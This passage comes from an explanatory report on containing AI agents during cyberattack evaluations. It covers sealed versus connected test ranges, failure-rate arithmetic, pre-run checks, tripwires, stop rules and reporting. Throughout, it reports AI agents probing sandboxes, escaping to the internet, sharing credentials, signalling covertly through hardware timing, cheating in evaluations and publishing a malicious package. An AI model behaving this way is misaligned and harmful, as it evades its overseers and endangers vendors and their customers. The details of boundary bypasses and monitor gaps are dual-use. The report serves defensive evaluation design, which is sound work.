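Some critics would allow no outward path. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's package proxy was unnecessary. He would instead have the AI agent ask a person, or another agent outside the sandbox, to place each package in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally put a hardware data diode around the sandbox.

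Keirstead's first proposal would work well for software packages, which someone can inspect and copy in. It works less well for a cloud verdict, which depends on a file the AI agent has just written. The verdict may be useful for only a few seconds. With a data diode, no verdict or command could come back, so the evaluator would have to analyse exported logs or replay the attack later.

An open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, takes a more moderate position. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the signatories want organisations to start with an air gap for models that can find and exploit software flaws. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how unpredictable its behaviour is. They also propose an international body to set containment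 standards and want organisations to record and publish containment failures.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the added security would justify this, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. His objection is about the data centres where models train and run. Sealing a test range of 20 machines costs far less, and the model can stay in its usual data centre if the evaluator restricts the channel that carries its commands.

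Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI models, also defends AISI's open-internet design. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he calls it "good science and reasonable practice", though he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, says in the same article that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI incidents. This oversimplifies OpenAI's case, because its staff investigated alerts in June and July but did not stop the tests permanently.

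Both sides want the test monitored, but they disagree about how much monitoring can achieve. A narrow connection to the vendor's cloud may be acceptable if monitoring reliably stops an AI agent before it harms anyone. But if the agent can find a new flaw in the permitted service and use it within minutes, the monitor may only record the damage. OpenAI's October findings strengthen the second view, although the company says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its controls, which it can only know about the attempts it has found.

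### Seven questions before opening a path

The following procedure draws on these rules and on the earlier findings about detection, filtering and uploads. Nobody has tested it as a whole. An evaluator answers the questions in order and keeps the range sealed as soon as one answer is reason enough to do so.

1. **What is the test meant to find out?** The evaluator writes down the sentence that the final report should be able to contain. If it would be just as true without the vendor's cloud, the range stays sealed.
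2. **How capable is the AI agent?** Past results show whether it can find unknown flaws in server software and how long it keeps trying. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the evaluator should assume that the agent will try forbidden routes. The answer also expires with each new model. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.
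3. **Would a sealed substitute answer the question?** A self-hosted server, exported logs or a replay may be enough, perhaps with a narrower claim.
4. **What is the worst outcome if the path fails?** The evaluator assumes that the AI agent controls every permitted service and lists who could suffer. With a vendor cloud, that list may include the vendor's other customers.
5. **How sensitive are the agent's tools?** Tools that exploit unpatched flaws, or that reveal what an unreleased model can do, are reasons to keep uploads off or the path closed.
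6. **Who approves the connection?** This should be a named senior person whose work does not depend on the result. The vendor should also agree in writing, because its service carries part of the risk.
7. **Who can stop the run?** Someone must be on duty for the whole run, with authority to stop it without asking. A different person should approve the restart, so that pressure to finish does not decide the matter.

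The fourth question should carry more weight than any estimate of how likely a path is to fail, because an evaluator can seldom measure that likelihood but can limit the harm a failure could do, for example by using a separate tenant.

### Two invented tests

Suppose a government evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can take over a company network of 25 machines by itself. A second evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent built on a model already on sale gets past one commercial EDR product in its default settings.

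| Question | Completing the attack | Evading the product |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Whether the agent reaches full control | How often it does so against the connected product |
| Capability | Unknown, possibly higher than any earlier model's | Known from public tests |
| Sealed substitute | A local sensor is enough, or none | Replay first, then a local imitation of any block |
| Worst outcome | Not acceptable for a path the test doesn't need | Harm to the vendor or its customers |
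| Tools | Secret until release | Mostly reproducible by anyone who buys access |
| Approval | The evaluator's usual process | A senior official and the vendor |
| Authority to stop | Operator on duty | Operator on duty, plus an automatic cut-off |
| Setting | Sealed | Sealed runs and replays, then a few live runs if needed |

The first evaluator can decide at the first question. The evaluator will report only whether the model took over the network, so a vendor connection would add risk without changing the answer. The evaluator gives up any claim about commercial defences.

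The second evaluator starts with sealed runs and replays the successful attacks against the connected product. If the product blocks none of them, a live run may be unnecessary. If it blocks most of them, the evaluator can first imitate those blocks in the sealed range. If the AI agent recovers there, but the product would then have taken further action that nobody can imitate, that would justify perhaps 20 live runs.

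One different answer can reverse this decision. Suppose the second evaluator were testing an unreleased model that finds unknown flaws in server software. The possible harm to the vendor's customers would be much harder to accept, and even the replay would expose the model's tools. The evaluator should then stop after the sealed runs, or after a replay without the secret tools, and publish a wide range instead of a precise rate.

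### Rare failures over many runs

The chance of a containment failure grows with the number of live runs. If each run independently has a chance *p* of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per run and 300 runs, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

| Chance of failure per run | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
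| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Limiting the second test to 20 live runs therefore reduces the total risk from 26% to 2% if the chance of a failure per run is 0.1%. But the evaluator doesn't know that chance, and clean runs can only put an upper limit on it. If it were 1%, 300 runs would still pass without a failure about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above roughly 1%. A common shortcut gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

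An evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to show in this way that the rate is below 0.1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and duration on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years if done one after another. The evaluator would also have to notice every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the rate could still be near 2% after 300 runs without an alarm.

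The chance per run also depends on how long the AI agent works. OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Help Net Security reports a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, nearly three times the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators can therefore infer little about runs of that length from a clean record on short runs, and they should publish how long the runs lasted as well as how many there were.

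Attacking the path directly is a better use of money than thousands of ordinary runs. The evaluator can tell an AI agent to escape and see which filter fails, as OpenAI did with its own services. Because the vendor owns its cloud, the evaluator must use a dummy server in its place unless the vendor has agreed to the attack. A test with a dummy server covers the proxy and firewalls but not the vendor's service behind them.

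### Why linked runs break the calculation

The formula assumes that a failure in one run doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. This is often false when runs share services. At OpenAI, AI agents passed credentials and methods to each other through the package service, and at AISI, later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of failure until one agent finds a way out and leaves instructions, and a 50% chance after that. If the first failure comes in run 100 of 300, about 100 of the remaining 200 runs should also fail.

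Runs affected by the same mistake are not independent, even if the AI agents never communicate. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI also disclosed an incident on a test network from Irregular, Anthropic's supplier. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in a single test scenario. Counting each affected run or customer as a separate failure would exaggerate how often such faults arise, and it would be just as misleading to count every clean run on other scenarios as separate proof of safety.

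Suppose an evaluator does 300 runs in 12 batches of 25 and sets up the network afresh for each batch. If a faulty set-up always causes a failure and a sound one never does, 300 clean runs count as only 12 clean set-ups. At 95% confidence, up to 22% of set-ups could still be faulty, whereas the simple calculation for runs gives an upper limit of 1%.

Separate virtual machines reduce this linkage but may not remove it. TechCentral.ie reports that some AI agents in OpenAI's October exercise communicated between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. Old alerts and new verdicts in a vendor tenant can also link runs. To keep runs close to independent, an evaluator should give each one fresh machines, fresh credentials and no shared writable storage, and avoid running them at the same time on the same hardware. Even then, runs built from the same template will share any fault in it.

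### Checks before a run

Anthropic believes that carefully validating every internet path before its tests would have helped reveal the open connections sooner. The table lists a minimum set of checks for a range with a vendor connection.

| Check | What the evaluator does | Reason to postpone the run |
|---|---|---|
| Outside paths | Tries to leave from every machine with administrator rights, directly, through the proxy and by name lookup | Anything not on the allow-list answers |
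| Vendor connection | Runs the vendor's own connection and detection tests | The product receives no cloud verdicts |
| Invented names | Looks up every fictional company, domain and software package from a separate computer | A stranger owns the name, or anyone could register it |
| Task | Solves it by the intended route | No such route works |
| Leftovers | Compares machines, tenant and storage with a clean copy | Files, accounts or alerts from earlier runs remain |
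| Stop switch | Triggers it in a trial run and times it | The path or the AI agent stays active |

Names that nobody owns are as dangerous as names that belong to a real company. A fictional company's setup instructions told new staff to install a Python package that did not exist, and Mythos 5 registered that name on PyPI for its malicious package. Evaluators can avoid this by using domain endings reserved for examples and by hosting every package that a document mentions inside the range.

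The check of outside paths should also record how firmly each boundary holds. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scoring scheme from March 2026 that is still under review. The scheme scores a boundary 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, and 2 if the program cannot bypass it but an operator can reconfigure it. Higher scores go to limits that nobody can undo once they apply or that are built into the structure. A sensor's proxy setting would score 1, and a firewall outside the range would score 2. The range isn't ready if the only control keeping traffic on the approved path scores 1.

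The AI agent's instructions need checking too. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Clear instructions are useful and easy to add, but OpenAI's result comes from a test of its own models, and even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts. The prompt can list the machines in scope without mentioning the vendor connection, since mentioning it would draw the agent's attention to it.

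Someone who did not build the range should run these checks before each batch and after every change. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over a few days can combine to create an unintended gap. If an outside company supplies the range, the evaluator should test the connections rather than accept a written assurance.

### Watching the run and stopping it

During the run, an automatic probe can try a forbidden destination every few minutes and raise an alarm if it gets through. OpenAI is adding such probes to its research systems, along with tripwires. A tripwire could be a fake password that no one has a legitimate reason to use, so any use reveals an intruder. In a range, the evaluator has to distinguish tripwires on the target machines, which the AI agent is allowed to try, from those on the proxy and control network, where any use should end the run.

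Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the staff on call let the run continue. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

When an alarm is raised on a range with a vendor connection, the evaluator should pause the run before investigating, because even 30 minutes is long enough to misuse a stolen credential. If the alarm is false, the pause gives the vendor extra time to analyse a file and may make the product look faster than it is, but the evaluator can mark such runs and analyse them separately. Staffing is a greater burden, because a run of 42.6 hours takes six eight-hour shifts, and the person on each shift needs the same authority to stop it.

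### What the report must state

Readers can interpret a result only if they know what kind of defence the AI agent faced. In its account of Zero Energy, for example, AISI disclosed the lack of incident response, the range's configuration faults and the age of the systems' security updates, which dated from before September 2026, according to Help Net Security. Readers can therefore judge how far the result applies to their own networks. A report on a test with a commercial security product needs to include several more details.

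| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Connection mode | Sealed, replayed or live, and which vendor services the range could reach | Treating a sealed sensor as the full product |
| Product version | Sensor, patterns, rules and licence level | Applying the result to a different product |
| Dates | Start and end of every run, and of any known vendor change | Mistaking a new rule for a weaker AI agent |
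| Submission settings | All upload routes, and whether any tool left the range | Assuming that the vendor had never seen the tools |
| Resets | What the evaluator cleared between runs, and what could not be cleared | Counting linked runs as independent |
| Blocked attempts | Number, destination, likely sender, and how the evaluator looked for them | Reading silence as proof of good behaviour |
| Decisions | Who approved the path, who could stop the run, and every pause | Mistaking a human action for the product's |

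Evaluators should report blocked attempts even when the count is zero. Some failed connections come from the sensors themselves, so a total alone is hard to interpret, but the destinations and times often show which ones came from the AI agent. Publishing counts from uneventful tests would also show how many permitted paths kept the agent contained and for how many hours, which the public record lacks.

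Some of this detail should stay out of the public version, because a full allow-list or a description of the tripwires would help an attacker, and future models may learn from anything published online. The evaluator can publish the type of connection and give the exact configuration to a reviewer under an agreement.

Evaluators still need to keep the complete record, because faults can come to light months later. SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. If an evaluator discovers in March that a firewall rule was wrong for part of November, they can use this record to identify the affected runs and correct those results without discarding the rest.
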